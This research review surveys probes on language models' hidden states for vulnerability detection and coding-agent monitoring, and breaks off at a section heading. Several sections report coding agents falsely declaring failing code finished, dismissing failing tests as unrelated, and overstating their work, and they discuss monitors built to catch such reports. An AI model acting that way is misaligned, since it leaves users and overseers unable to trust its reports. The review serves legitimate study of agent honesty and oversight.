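GPT-5.2 has the highest F1, 0.67, of the seven commercial and large open models in the study, mostly because it flags nearly everything. It tells the two versions apart in only 11% of pairs.

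The first column also has to be compared with random guessing. A model that flags functions at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p) and exactly backwards with the same probability. At p = 0.5, it would get 25% of pairs right, about the same as Grok. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the last column from the first. The difference is 21.7 points for Grok, 15.8 for Claude, 9.5 for Qwen3-8B and 9.2 for GPT-5.2. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

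Most of these models aren't answering at random, though, since 64 of the 68 give the two versions the same answer more often than they would if the answers were independent. The verdict seems to depend mainly on the code the two versions share, and the few lines that fix the flaw rarely change it.

In these tests, each model gave quick verdicts on single functions. Lbath and Amini (2026) point out in *REVA* that agents have found real vulnerabilities by running analysis tools, exploring the surrounding code and testing hypotheses. None of the 68 models could do any of that here, so the results are a poor guide to what a strong model can find with more time and context.

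In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) found the same pattern in Python. He asked five open-weight models with 7 to 33 billion parameters to review 147 real vulnerabilities and their fixes. The models gave the vulnerable and fixed versions the same written verdict in 72% to 97% of pairs, even when they reasoned step by step first.

The model's probability of "yes" is more informative than the word it writes, because the probability almost always differs between the two versions. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.81 for the vulnerable version and 0.78 for the fixed one, it will normally write "yes" for both, but the probabilities still rank them correctly. In practice, this ranking was right in only 34% to 58% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 50% for guessing.

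### Probes on a reviewer's hidden states

Wiryadi studies reviewers because the most widely used coding agents run on closed models, but a company could still have an open-weight model read the agent's code and put a probe on that model.

He trained a probe for each of the five reviewers on SVEN's Python functions, which cover four types of weakness. The 147 test vulnerabilities are of other types, and each has a fix that changes a single function. The table shows how often each method gave the vulnerable version the higher score, in percent:

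| Reviewer | Probe | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "yes" after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.2 | 43.8 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.2 | 49.0 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 60.8 | 33.6 | 44.7 |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4 | 50.3 | 56.2 |

The probe beats guessing for all five models, which is decent evidence that the signal carries over to new types of weakness. For types that were in the training data, the probe ranked 65% to 80% of pairs correctly. But the probe's lead over the model's own probability after reasoning is statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. The paper's claim that prompting misses the signal holds for written verdicts and quick answers, but is much weaker when the model reasons first.

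DeepSeek-Coder's 33.6% is also well below chance. The model usually gave the *fixed* function the higher probability of "yes", so reversing the score would have ranked about 66% of pairs correctly, more than the probe did. This is possibly because fixes often add code that escapes or validates input, which the model may associate with vulnerabilities. You would need labelled examples to know to reverse the score, but the probe needs them too.

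The biggest gap in this evidence is the lack of a text-only baseline. Fixes often add code, so a probe might detect which version is longer or has more checks. Wiryadi's probes may be especially sensitive to length because they take the largest value of each dimension over many tokens, and a longer function has more chances to produce a large value.

Cichoń and Dmitruk did include such baselines. They took six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and compared four ways of getting a judgement from each. One of these is an activation oracle, an add-on trained to let a model answer questions in words about hidden states inserted into it. Here is how often each method ranked the vulnerable version higher on the 1,000 pairs, with ties counted as half:

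| Method | Correct rankings |
|---|---|
| Written verdict | 50–57% |
| Probability of "yes" | 45–55% |
| Activation oracle | 43–52% |
| Probe | 81–82% |
| Text classifier (TF-IDF) | 73% |
| Calling the shorter version vulnerable | 87.5% |

The best method is to pick the shorter function as the flawed one, since the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of pairs. The paper elsewhere reports a higher score, 91%, for the same rule. The probe does worse than this rule but far better than the model's own answers, and the oracle does no better than guessing.

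To rule out length, Cichoń and Dmitruk looked at the 564 pairs whose lengths differ by less than 5%. Across 67 models, the median probe was right on 78% of these pairs, compared with 64% for the text classifier. They conclude that the probe uses content that length doesn't explain.

The paper's own counts suggest that this control doesn't work. The vulnerable version is longer in only 125 of the full set of 1,000 pairs. Even if all 125 are among the 564 closely matched pairs, the fixed version is still longer in the other 439, or 78%. Picking the shorter function as the vulnerable one would therefore do at least as well as the median probe. The paper's summary gives length a score of 50% on the matched pairs, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. A probe might not detect a length difference of a few tokens, but it could detect the added check that causes it.

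The 125 pairs where the fix removed code are a better test, because the shortcut gives the wrong answer on them. The median probe was right on 55% of them, close to chance. Cichoń and Dmitruk accept that the probe depends on code that the fix adds. It may have learned to recognize bounds checks and null checks, which is useful, but a function can have many checks and still lack the one it needs.

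The probe's accuracy is also nearly the same across all 67 models, between 76% and 83%, even though the models' verdicts vary widely. This is easier to explain if the probe is detecting a feature of the text that any of these models would represent than if it is picking up each model's understanding of the flaw.

### Why a good ranking can make a poor alarm

In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) report an even better ranking but argue that it still doesn't give a usable detector. They studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on three datasets of vulnerable and fixed C functions. From the training data, they computed the mean difference between the model's internal states on vulnerable and fixed functions, then tested this direction on new pairs. In their main results, the vulnerable version lay further along it in 87% to 88%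 of pairs. The averages for different groups of models were 83% to 86%.

They then trained probes to classify each function without its partner. The best AUC was 0.648, and a small neural network did no better. The hidden states clearly contain other information about the code, since similar probes could usually distinguish one type of vulnerability from another, with a median AUC of 0.877.

A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose three functions have these risk scores:

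| Function | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The vulnerable version scores higher in every pair, so the ranking within pairs is perfect. But no single cut-off separates the vulnerable versions from the fixed ones. For example, a cut-off of 3.1 flags the fixed version of A and misses the vulnerable version of C. The vulnerable function scores higher in only six of the nine possible pairings of a vulnerable function with a fixed one, so the AUC is 0.67. With 100 functions spaced in the same way, the AUC would be 0.505.

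The scores vary because functions differ in size, purpose and style. Comparing two versions of the same function cancels out these differences, but an alarm has to work despite them. Every function appears once with each label, so differences between functions can only add noise, whereas differences in task difficulty inflated a pooled AUC.

If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.648 means that vulnerable functions score about half a standard deviation higher than secure ones on average. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of secure functions would catch only about 23% of vulnerable ones. The best possible accuracy on a test with equal numbers of secure and vulnerable functions would be about 61%.

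Lbath and Amini's REVA is a detector that judges functions one at a time. They describe it as screening code in real time as coding agents generate it, but using it inside an agent is still only a plan. An open-weight model other than the one that wrote the code reads each finished function in a single pass, along with information such as a description of the module's likely attackers and a static analyser's findings. A probe then turns the reading model's hidden states into a risk score.

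On 435 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a dataset of real vulnerabilities, REVA's accuracy was 59% to 60% with three models. The same models were 7 to 9 points less accurate when asked for a yes or no on the same prompt. REVA roughly matched the best agent-based detector that Lbath and Amini ran, and took about one second per function, while the agents took minutes. The security context made no significant difference, so most of the signal came from the function itself.

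With its best single model, REVA is 60% accurate. It catches 60% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 40% of secure ones, which makes it a weak detector. If 20 out of 1,000 new functions were vulnerable, REVA would catch 12 of them and raise 392 false alarms, so only 3% of its warnings would be right. Lbath and Amini plan to adjust the cut-off to each project and function, and to pass only the riskiest functions to a slower detector.

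The way a probe combines tokens also affects its accuracy. REVA learns which tokens to give more weight, and replacing this with a plain average lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points. Melo and colleagues' probes average over all tokens, which would dilute a flaw that affects only a few of them, so their results may understate how well a probe can do with one function.

Melo and colleagues suggest using the ranking in code review, where a tool could compare the old and new versions of a function and warn when an edit moves the hidden state towards the vulnerable end. This seems more promising than an alarm, but it can't help with newly written functions, which have no earlier version.

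It's also unclear whether the direction measures risk. The secure version in every pair is the later one, so, as Melo and colleagues point out, the direction might just separate code before an edit from code after it. Directions derived from one family of flaws correctly ranked an average of 84% of pairs from other families, which could mean that they track either risk in general or the general effects of editing. The ranking was also as good at layer 3 as halfway through the model, so it may rely on a fairly simple cue in the text.

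Length could be part of that cue. In one of the three datasets, the vulnerable functions are 20% longer on average. Melo and colleagues report length-corrected figures only for the probes that classify single functions, not for the ranking. They also don't report how often picking a version by length alone would be right.

The direction still needs to be tested on edits that have nothing to do with security, such as renaming variables or simplifying a loop. If the direction measures risk, these edits should raise the score about as often as they lower it. Melo and colleagues couldn't run this test for lack of data. The closest dataset they found was for C++ and had 16 examples.

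## What coding agents' states carry about a program under edit

Most of the probes so far read a model's hidden states as it processes a single function that fits in its context. A coding agent works on a whole repository and sees only the files it opens. Each edit changes the program, so the correct label can change many times in a run. The agent also runs code, which puts error messages and test results into its context.

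Suppose an agent makes an edit that doesn't fix the bug, and it sees the tests fail. At step 30 it makes a second edit, which works, and at step 31 it sees the tests pass. A probe that predicts "correct" at step 32 would be right, but it may only be detecting the test output from step 31.

### Four labels for a changing program

Silva and colleagues collected 22,714 trajectories from two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Both ran inside mini-swe-agent, a small program that lets a model edit a repository and run commands. The models attempted all 1,231 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro up to ten times each, with a limit of 100 steps per run. The median run had 52 steps and two edits.

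After every edit, Silva and colleagues saved the program and evaluated it outside the run. They recorded whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes all the tests, and, for programs under repair, whether fewer tests fail and whether a test that used to pass now fails. These labels apply to every step until the next edit. In the example above, steps 21 to 29 all get the first edit's labels, and the steps before 21 get the original repository's labels.

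They then trained a separate logistic regression for each label at layers 1, 11, 21, 31 and 40, using 22.4 million hidden states in total. The table shows the AUC at the best layer, with the AUC at layer 1 in brackets:

| Label | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 (0.50) | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.78 (0.76) | 0.74 (0.73) |
| Passes all tests | 0.73 (0.59) | 0.83 (0.65) | 0.73 (0.59) | 0.83 (0.66) |
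| Fewer failing tests | 0.71 (0.62) | 0.81 (0.65) | 0.72 (0.66) | 0.84 (0.74) |
| New regression | 0.68 (0.55) | 0.72 (0.53) | 0.75 (0.68) | 0.79 (0.71) |

For the three labels based on tests, the AUC is lowest at layer 1, peaks at layer 21 or 31, and drops at the last layer. The pass probes also transfer fairly well between benchmarks. When trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, they reached a best AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for Qwen and 0.65 to 0.67 for Laguna, a loss of 0.05 to 0.09.

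The paper also lists calibration among its results, but it does not compare predicted probabilities with actual pass rates. Its only evidence for calibration is a remark about the Brier score for parsing, which is a poor guide.

### Whether the program parses

On SWE-bench Verified, more than 92% of the labels for parsing are positive, because the tasks are in Python and both models rarely write invalid Python. Always predicting a 92% chance of parsing would give a Brier score of about 0.07 (0.92 × 0.08), which looks excellent even though the prediction never changes. On SWE-bench Pro, where 52% to 57% of the labels are positive, always predicting the share of positive labels would score about 0.25.

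Silva and colleagues blame the imbalance for the near-chance AUCs on Verified. Imbalance leaves a probe with few failures to learn from, though it doesn't lower an AUC directly. Up to 600,000 of Laguna's hidden states on Verified could come from programs that don't parse, but long stretches of them share a single broken version, so there are far fewer distinct failures than states.

The AUC of 0.78 on SWE-bench Pro is the study's main evidence that an agent's hidden states carry information about compilation. However, the benchmark mixes programming languages, and code in some of them may fail to compile much more often than code in others. Suppose half the states come from languages in which 80% of versions compile and half from languages in which 30% do, so that 55% compile overall, as in the real data. A score that depends only on the language would then have an AUC of 0.75, close to the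 probes' 0.74 and 0.78. Repositories that fail to build before the agent edits them would have a similar effect.

Two results fit this explanation. First, the probes do nearly as well at layer 1 as at their best layer. It seems unlikely that a model could check the syntax of a program spread over several files after one layer of processing, but recognising TypeScript is much easier. Second, when Silva and colleagues tested the Pro probes on Verified, where every program is in Python, the AUC fell to between 0.45 and 0.55. They attribute this to the different failure rates, but a score that detected syntax errors should still rank most broken programs below working ones.

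Testing the probes within each language would settle the matter, but Silva and colleagues don't report results by language. Until someone does, AutoProbe's result on predicting whether DevEval programs run at all is better evidence, because those programs are all in Python and the classes are reasonably balanced.

### Before and after the first edit

The test-based labels have a different problem because all three are always 0 before the first edit, and Silva and colleagues include those steps in the data. Every task starts with at least one failing test, so the unedited repository can't count as passing. It also can't have fewer failing tests than it started with, or any regressions.

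This makes it possible to score well just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Suppose every agent makes its first edit halfway through its run, and the program passes from then on in half the runs and never passes in the other half. A quarter of all states then have the label "passes". If each state scores 1 when the agent has made an edit and 0 when it hasn't, all the passing states score 1, and so do a third of the failing ones. The AUC is 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.83, the same as Qwen's best result for passing all tests.

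The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. If the first edit came a quarter of the way through, the AUC would be 0.70. But it shows how much of the result a very simple cue could explain. The cue would work equally well on both benchmarks, so the transfer results don't rule it out. The study's two main controls, shuffling the labels and separating the tasks into training and test sets, don't rule it out either.

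Silva and colleagues interpret Qwen's higher AUCs as a sign that Qwen encodes the program's properties more strongly than Laguna does. The difference may partly come from the number of edits per run. On Verified, Qwen's median run has only one edit, so its label can change at most once, while Laguna's median run has two.

A fairer test would leave out everything before the first edit. It would also compare the probe with a classifier given only the step number, the number of edits so far and the task's programming language. Comparing a failing and a passing version within the same run would be stricter still, since it would hold the task constant.

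### Test output in the context

mini-swe-agent keeps the whole history in the context, so every hidden state after a test run can depend on its output. The benchmark's own tests are normally hidden from the agent, which means the output doesn't contain the pass label itself. But agents usually write a script that reproduces the bug, and its result is often a good guide. For the regression label the leak is more direct, because an agent that runs the repository's existing tests may see exactly which of them its edit has broken.

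For regressions, it also matters where a probe gets its information. An edit to one file can break a test that depends on another file the agent has never opened. The hidden states could still contain a hint, for example if the edit changes a widely used function. But a probe that reaches 0.79 on the regression label could owe much of that score to a list of failed tests.

Silva and colleagues define a latent program representation as something captured independently of the tokens the agent has written or will write. Their experiment doesn't test this independence. They take hidden states only from the tokens the agent generates, not from tool outputs, though later generated tokens can still draw on those outputs. They don't compare states from before and after a test run or train a classifier on the visible text.

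Their data would allow the first comparison. The agent writes an edit and then receives the tool's output, so the last token of the editing step comes after the new code but before any result from running it. A probe restricted to those tokens couldn't use output about the current version, although earlier failures would still be in the context.

*REVEAL* (2026) uses a more systematic version of this idea. It has a fixed model re-read recorded trajectories, and takes hidden states at four positions around each exchange with the environment:

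1. the last token of the agent's previous response
2. the last token of the input, after the feedback has arrived
3. the first token of the agent's next response
4. the last token of that response.

If Silva and colleagues' pass label had an AUC of 0.60 at the first position, before the feedback arrived, and 0.80 at the second, two thirds of the later signal above chance would have been absent before the feedback. Because the model re-reads a trajectory produced by another agent, this method can also be used with agents whose hidden states are private. The states then come from a reader of the code rather than its writer, as in most of the work on security review.

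### Predicting edits the agent hasn't made yet

The study's most surprising claim is that hidden states predict the results of future edits. For each number of steps k from 0 to 50, Silva and colleagues trained a probe to predict the label that would apply k steps later. They call the range over which the probes can do this the agent's "latent programming horizon".

To compare the same states at every k, they left out the last 50 steps of each run. This removed all runs shorter than 50 steps, nearly half of the total. These are the approximate AUCs for Laguna at the best layer, for passing all tests:

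| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The AUC falls steeply over the first 25 steps, the figure given in the paper's summary, then levels off and is still slightly above 0.5 at 50 steps. The curves for Qwen have the same shape, as do those from a second analysis, which is limited to 15 steps ahead and keeps nearly all the runs.

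The label 25 steps from now is often the same as the current label. If the agent makes no edits in between, predicting the future program means predicting the current one. Even if the agent does edit, a program that failed its tests before will often fail them afterwards.

The effect of this persistence is easy to estimate. Suppose a share s of the labels carry over unchanged, the rest are replaced by unrelated ones, and the probe detects nothing except the current label. The AUC at k steps is then

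AUC(k) = 0.5 + s × (AUC(0) − 0.5).

On Verified, Laguna's median run has 55 steps and two edits. If the edits fall at random, a 25-step window misses both about 30% of the time. With s = 0.3, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.58, which is above the probe's 0.55. Persistence could therefore account for the whole 25-step result on this benchmark.

On Pro, the median run has 56 steps and four edits, and the same calculation gives s = 0.09 and an AUC of 0.53, compared with the actual 0.65. Reaching 0.65 would require 47% of the labels to carry over. That is possible, because many edits leave the test result unchanged, but Silva and colleagues don't report how often the label changes. These numbers are rough, since the runs with at least 50 steps probably contain more edits than the median run.

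Task difficulty is another likely cause of the plateau. A hidden state early in a run can indicate that the task is hard, and a hard task is more likely to have a failing program at any later step. A prediction based on difficulty gets no worse as k increases, so the curve flattens above 0.5. Splitting the data by task, as Silva and colleagues did, doesn't remove differences in difficulty.

Only edits that change the label could provide evidence of real anticipation. For instance, researchers could take all the failing programs that are one step away from an edit and test whether the hidden state predicts which edits will make the tests pass. They would need to compare runs of the same task, and the probe would need to predict better than a baseline that uses the text of the agent's plan, since agents often describe an edit before making it.

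### The same runs, one task at a time

In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) later used some of the same trajectories to compare successful and failed runs of the same task. They fed the recorded SWE-bench Verified runs back through Laguna and Qwen, stopping after 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the agent's turns, and trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state to predict whether the run would eventually succeed.

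The average within-task AUC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, though one Qwen configuration reached a statistically significant 0.551. The Laguna test used 142 tasks with both outcomes, enough to make a true AUC above about 0.55 unlikely but not to rule out one around 0.53. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues planted a feature that revealed the outcome, their method detected it, so the null result probably doesn't come from a broken probe.

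The hidden states did contain other information. Probes identified the repository almost perfectly (AUC up to 1.00) and predicted the length of the trajectory well (R² up to 0.98). When all the tasks were pooled, a baseline with only three features (the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns) predicted Laguna's outcomes better than the probe, by 0.07 after the first turn and 0.03 after the tenth. Within a task, the baseline was no better than guessing.

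These results bear most directly on the look-ahead plateau. Qwen's median run on Verified has 39 steps, so turn 10 is usually about 29 steps from the end. If early hidden states contained much information about how a particular attempt would turn out, these results should have shown some of it. They didn't, which suggests that the plateau mostly reflects the task rather than the particular attempt.

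These results are weaker evidence about the current program. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome from the first few turns, when many agents are still reading files, whereas Silva and colleagues predicted the status of each version throughout the run. The later study also left out Laguna runs of more than 16,000 tokens to save memory, which may have removed many of the long runs with several edits. Nobody has run the within-task test on the current program's labels.

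### Warning signs in the first few steps

Other results on early warnings are more encouraging. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) applies probes to small models playing TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. After one round of TextCraft, the probes predicted eventual failure with an AUC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three.

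Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that early predictions like these can reflect the difficulty of the task. The model's strength may matter too. On a benchmark with 17 models, they tried to predict success from visible features of the run, such as message lengths and error messages. The within-task AUC was 0.83 for the weakest model but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This may be because weak agents can fail visibly, by repeating themselves or issuing invalid commands, while a stronger agent can misunderstand the bug even when its steps are sensible.

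Signals specific to a run also take time to appear. For coding agents based on three Llama-3 models, the within-task AUC from visible features was 0.52 after two turns and 0.65 after 20, though only the longer runs were left by then. On the Laguna and Qwen trajectories, visible features stayed near chance early in the run and reached 0.66 only when the full run was used.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed Laguna's recorded runs under a fixed token budget and simulated monitors of different quality to find out how good a warning would have to be. Stopping a run after five turns saves tokens if the run was going to fail, but wastes the work done so far if it was going to succeed. Adding a monitor to a good method of choosing tasks increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor's within-task AUC was at least 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The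 early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

Information about difficulty was much more useful for deciding which tasks to use the tokens on in the first place. With 2 million tokens, Qwen solved 53 tasks when they were taken in turn, and 162 when priority went to tasks that Laguna had often solved and that needed few tokens from Qwen. Achieving the second figure requires knowing in advance how many tokens Qwen needs for each task on average.

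### Overthinking and overacting

A probe can also predict how an agent is behaving rather than whether its program works. *TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for two habits that set in during long runs. In overthinking, the agent keeps reasoning about information it already has. In overacting, it issues one command after another without taking in the results or learning anything new.

They labelled individual steps as overthinking, overacting or "calibrated", and found two directions in the hidden states, one leading from calibrated steps to overthinking and the other from calibrated steps to overacting. Projections onto these directions separated the steps with an AUC of about 0.9. During a run, their method projects each step's hidden state onto both directions and moves the state back towards the calibrated region if it has drifted too far.

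This steering raised the average share of tasks solved by 5.8 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and 4.8 points for Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, across SWE-bench Verified and two other agent benchmarks. It also cut the number of steps by up to 26%. This is better evidence of practical value than Silva and colleagues offer, since they didn't try to change their agents' behavior.

The labels in this work describe the agent's behaviour rather than the state of the program, although Silva and colleagues cite it as early detection of failures. An agent can overthink after fixing the bug, or work efficiently and still leave a test failing. A reader could probably spot many of these steps from the text alone, so the AUC of 0.9 is less surprising than it looks. The same steering might help on any long task, including those that don't involve code.

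How much to intervene probably depends on the situation. Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, point out that further investigation helps when a failure is unfamiliar but delays the repair once the agent has enough evidence. Their method chooses between several ways of steering at every turn, scoring each by its predicted benefit. This prediction can come from how well the resulting hidden states match the desired behaviour.

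When the task ends, the method compares the predictions with the actual result. For example, if it used only one kind of steering and the predictions added up to 12, but the task earned a reward of 9, it lowers its estimate for that kind of steering. The correction is larger than 3, to make up for tasks in which the method switched between options and the error couldn't be traced to one of them. On two coding benchmarks, this did better than applying the same steering all the time. Luan and colleagues include the correction because an agent can fail a task even when its hidden states match the desired behaviour.

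## Agents that declare failing code finished

A coding agent decides when to stop, and it usually ends with a report that the work is complete. If the code doesn't work, that report is a false completion claim. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives agents a long series of programming steps in which they build on their own code. In 52% of the steps they failed, the agents reported completion and named no failing check or missing requirement. They did the same in 73% of the steps they passed. If half of all steps passed, such a report would raise the chance that a step passed from 50% to only 58%.

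Suppose an agent has to repair a function that parses dates, and its new version breaks on leap years. It could still end up reporting success in any of these ways:

- It never detects the fault, because none of its tests includes a leap year.
- It sees a leap-year test fail and explains the failure away, for example by writing that the test was already failing before its edit.
- Its hidden states carry a sign of failure, but nothing in its reasoning or its report mentions a problem.

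Better tests can expose a fault the agent never detected, and reading the whole trajectory can reveal a failure the agent explained away. A reader would need a probe only to find signs of a fault that appear nowhere in the text.

### Faults that the agent's own tests miss

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, tested ten coding agents, including agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 tasks. Each task has 2 to 10 stages, and at each new stage the agent must extend the feature it has already built. Hidden tests check the new behaviour after every stage, but the agent never gets the results. Three language models labelled what the agents did, including whether their last test run passed. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 91% of the labels about the last test run.

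The agents' last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages whose last test run failed and 50.4% of all stages. Comparing agents on the same stage of the same task narrows the gap to 52.9% versus 47.9%, so differences in task difficulty don't explain why the gap is small.

One likely reason is that the same misunderstanding can produce both the code and the test. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 46 of them, the first expectation that the code failed to meet was in the agent's specifications or followed from them. *Multi-step SWE* describes a similar case, in which an agent using Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of the arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although the standard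 that defines the correct order was in its workspace.

Agents also overlooked earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage. When they noticed an error, they repaired it in 34 of 50 cases.

In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measure self-checking at an earlier point in the run. They studied ten agents that work through a command line, on a benchmark called TerminalBench 2.1. Language-model judges marked the first moment in each run at which the agent had a complete solution. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment in a fresh environment and ran the official tests, so they could compare the agent's own verdict with the truth. These are the averages across agents:

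- The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions.
- Their checks exposed an error in 61.4% of the wrong solutions.
- When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time.
- When the checks found no error, the solution was correct 51.5% of the time.
- The agents successfully repaired 49.4% of the wrong solutions in which they had detected an error.

The 51.5% should be compared with the share of first solutions that are correct, which the rates together imply was only about 31%. Finding no error therefore raised the chance of a correct solution by around 20 points, which makes it far more informative than the final tests in FEATUREARC. The difference makes sense if agents use their tests to find and repair faults during the run, because the faults left at the end are then mostly ones that those tests can't expose.

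At these average rates, agents would detect errors in about 61 of 100 wrong first solutions and repair 30 of those. That leaves 39 with no detected error and 31 with an error that the agent detected but didn't repair. In the second group, some agents may have run out of time instead of claiming success.

### Failures that agents explain away

In FEATUREARC, 367 stages ended on a failing test. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent wrote that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed beforehand. It ran the same test on the starting code to check this in only 23 of the 321. These figures exclude stages where the agent repaired the code and the test then passed, so 87.5% is not the share of all failing tests that agents dismiss.

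Some of the explanations may well have been right. About 166 of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. The agent gave such an explanation in all but 46 stages, so at least 120 of the 321 dismissals came from stages where the new feature worked. But agents rarely ran the one check that would have shown whether an explanation was right.

*Multi-step SWE* gives examples of agents that noticed a problem and wrongly accepted it. An agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got NaN ("not a number") where the documentation specified 0. It accepted this because the previous release's code did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. In another run, an agent using Claude Fable 5.1 decided that 11 methods flagged by its own type checker were acceptable.

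*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes three similar cases from its review of 45 failed command-line tasks by an agent using Kimi K3. Each time, the agent noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on a defect in its own test set-up, a fix it had already applied, or the way the original software behaved. In all three, the agent dismissed a test that the grader later found failing.

An agent can also have clear evidence of failure in its context and not mention it. *RUIBench* (2026) studied coding agents that control robots through camera images. A fresh judge, shown only the final images the agent had already received, recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false completion claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

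### Checking reports against the record

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) classified 339 claims from real conversations between developers and agents. The agents had admitted that these claims were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them, and 69.3% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent added calls to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. But its routine discarded every SQL statement because each block began with a comment.

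They then took a separate sample of 435 work reports and compared each with the messages and tool outputs that came before it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%). The "unfaithful" label also includes wrong counts, mistaken technical explanations and claims that went beyond the evidence but may have been true, so 37.2% isn't the share of reports that cover up broken code.

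Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses only text. It has GPT-6 Astra break a report into claims and compare each one with the record, guided by the types of error the researchers had found. The detector caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

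So a text monitor can catch most of the unfaithful claims that people can identify from the record. We can't infer from this how often the record contains no sign of a problem, because the annotators used the same record to decide which claims were unfaithful. If neither the agent nor the user had found a fault, the annotators would often have had no basis for calling the report unfaithful.

Text monitors also differ in how well they detect false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language-model judges often accept these claims because they treat the agent's confident closing message as evidence. Simple classifiers, including one based on word frequencies, detected false successes reliably on the benchmarks their training data came from.

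### The argument for encoded doubt

The case that an agent has doubts about its code and leaves them out of its report depends on four premises:

1. When the agent claims success, its hidden states predict whether the code fails.
2. They predict it better than the difficulty of the task and the visible test output do.
3. The model could use this information when it writes its report.
4. The report leaves it out.

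"Doubt" here means only a signal of this kind, and the argument doesn't require the model to experience anything.

### Do hidden states predict failure at the moment of the claim?

No published study appears to test whether a coding agent's hidden states, as it declares its work finished, predict the hidden test results. Silva and colleagues report an AUC of up to 0.83 for predicting whether the current program passes, but they pool states from whole runs. Part of that score may come from detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet, which doesn't help at the end of a run, when nearly every agent has made edits.

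The nearest test comes from outside programming. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) studies decision models, which choose an agent's next action from a fixed list in a single pass. The input contains the goal, a record of the agent's past actions and an observation of the current state. In one example, the goal is to turn on Wi-Fi and the record includes a claim that the agent has done so, but the screen shows the switch set to "Off". The model gave a probability of 0.65 to "stop", which would have ended the task as a success, although a probe on its hidden state gave a probability of 0.00 that the step had worked.

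They built many such cases for phone apps, a text-based household game (ALFWorld) and a simulated shop (WebShop). When the record falsely claimed success, four decision models still stopped, moved on or bought the item in 53% to 100% of cases. Three of the four are open models, so the researchers could also train probes on them. They then compared the probes with the models' own outputs, using only inputs whose record claimed success. These are the AUCs for detecting whether the step had really worked:

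| Setting | Model's own output | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Household game | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 |
| Simulated shop | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 |

This is good evidence that a model can act as if a step succeeded while its hidden states indicate that the step failed. But the models are small, and they choose an action instead of writing a report. More importantly, their input always contains evidence of the failure, such as the "Off" switch, and a coding agent has no equivalent evidence when its tests miss a fault.

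In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) study the reports agents write in everyday tasks such as sorting email and returning purchases. In what they call a preliminary experiment, they trained probes to detect false or misleading statements. Each probe scores the tokens the agent wrote, and the highest token score becomes the score for the whole run. The probes used hidden states from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of other models' runs, so the results can show what a second model detects in the transcript, but not what the agent's own states contained when it wrote the report.

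The first premise is therefore plausible but untested for code. The signal may also be weaker at the end of a run than in ordinary code samples, because the agent has usually repaired the faults it recognised. If it misunderstood the task, its states may reflect the misunderstanding and contain no warning. Failing to find a signal with linear probes wouldn't rule one out, because a nonlinear probe might still detect it. For GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning level, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a linear probe predicted success with an AUC of 0.64 and a small neural network with 0.76.

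### Do they add to task difficulty and test output?

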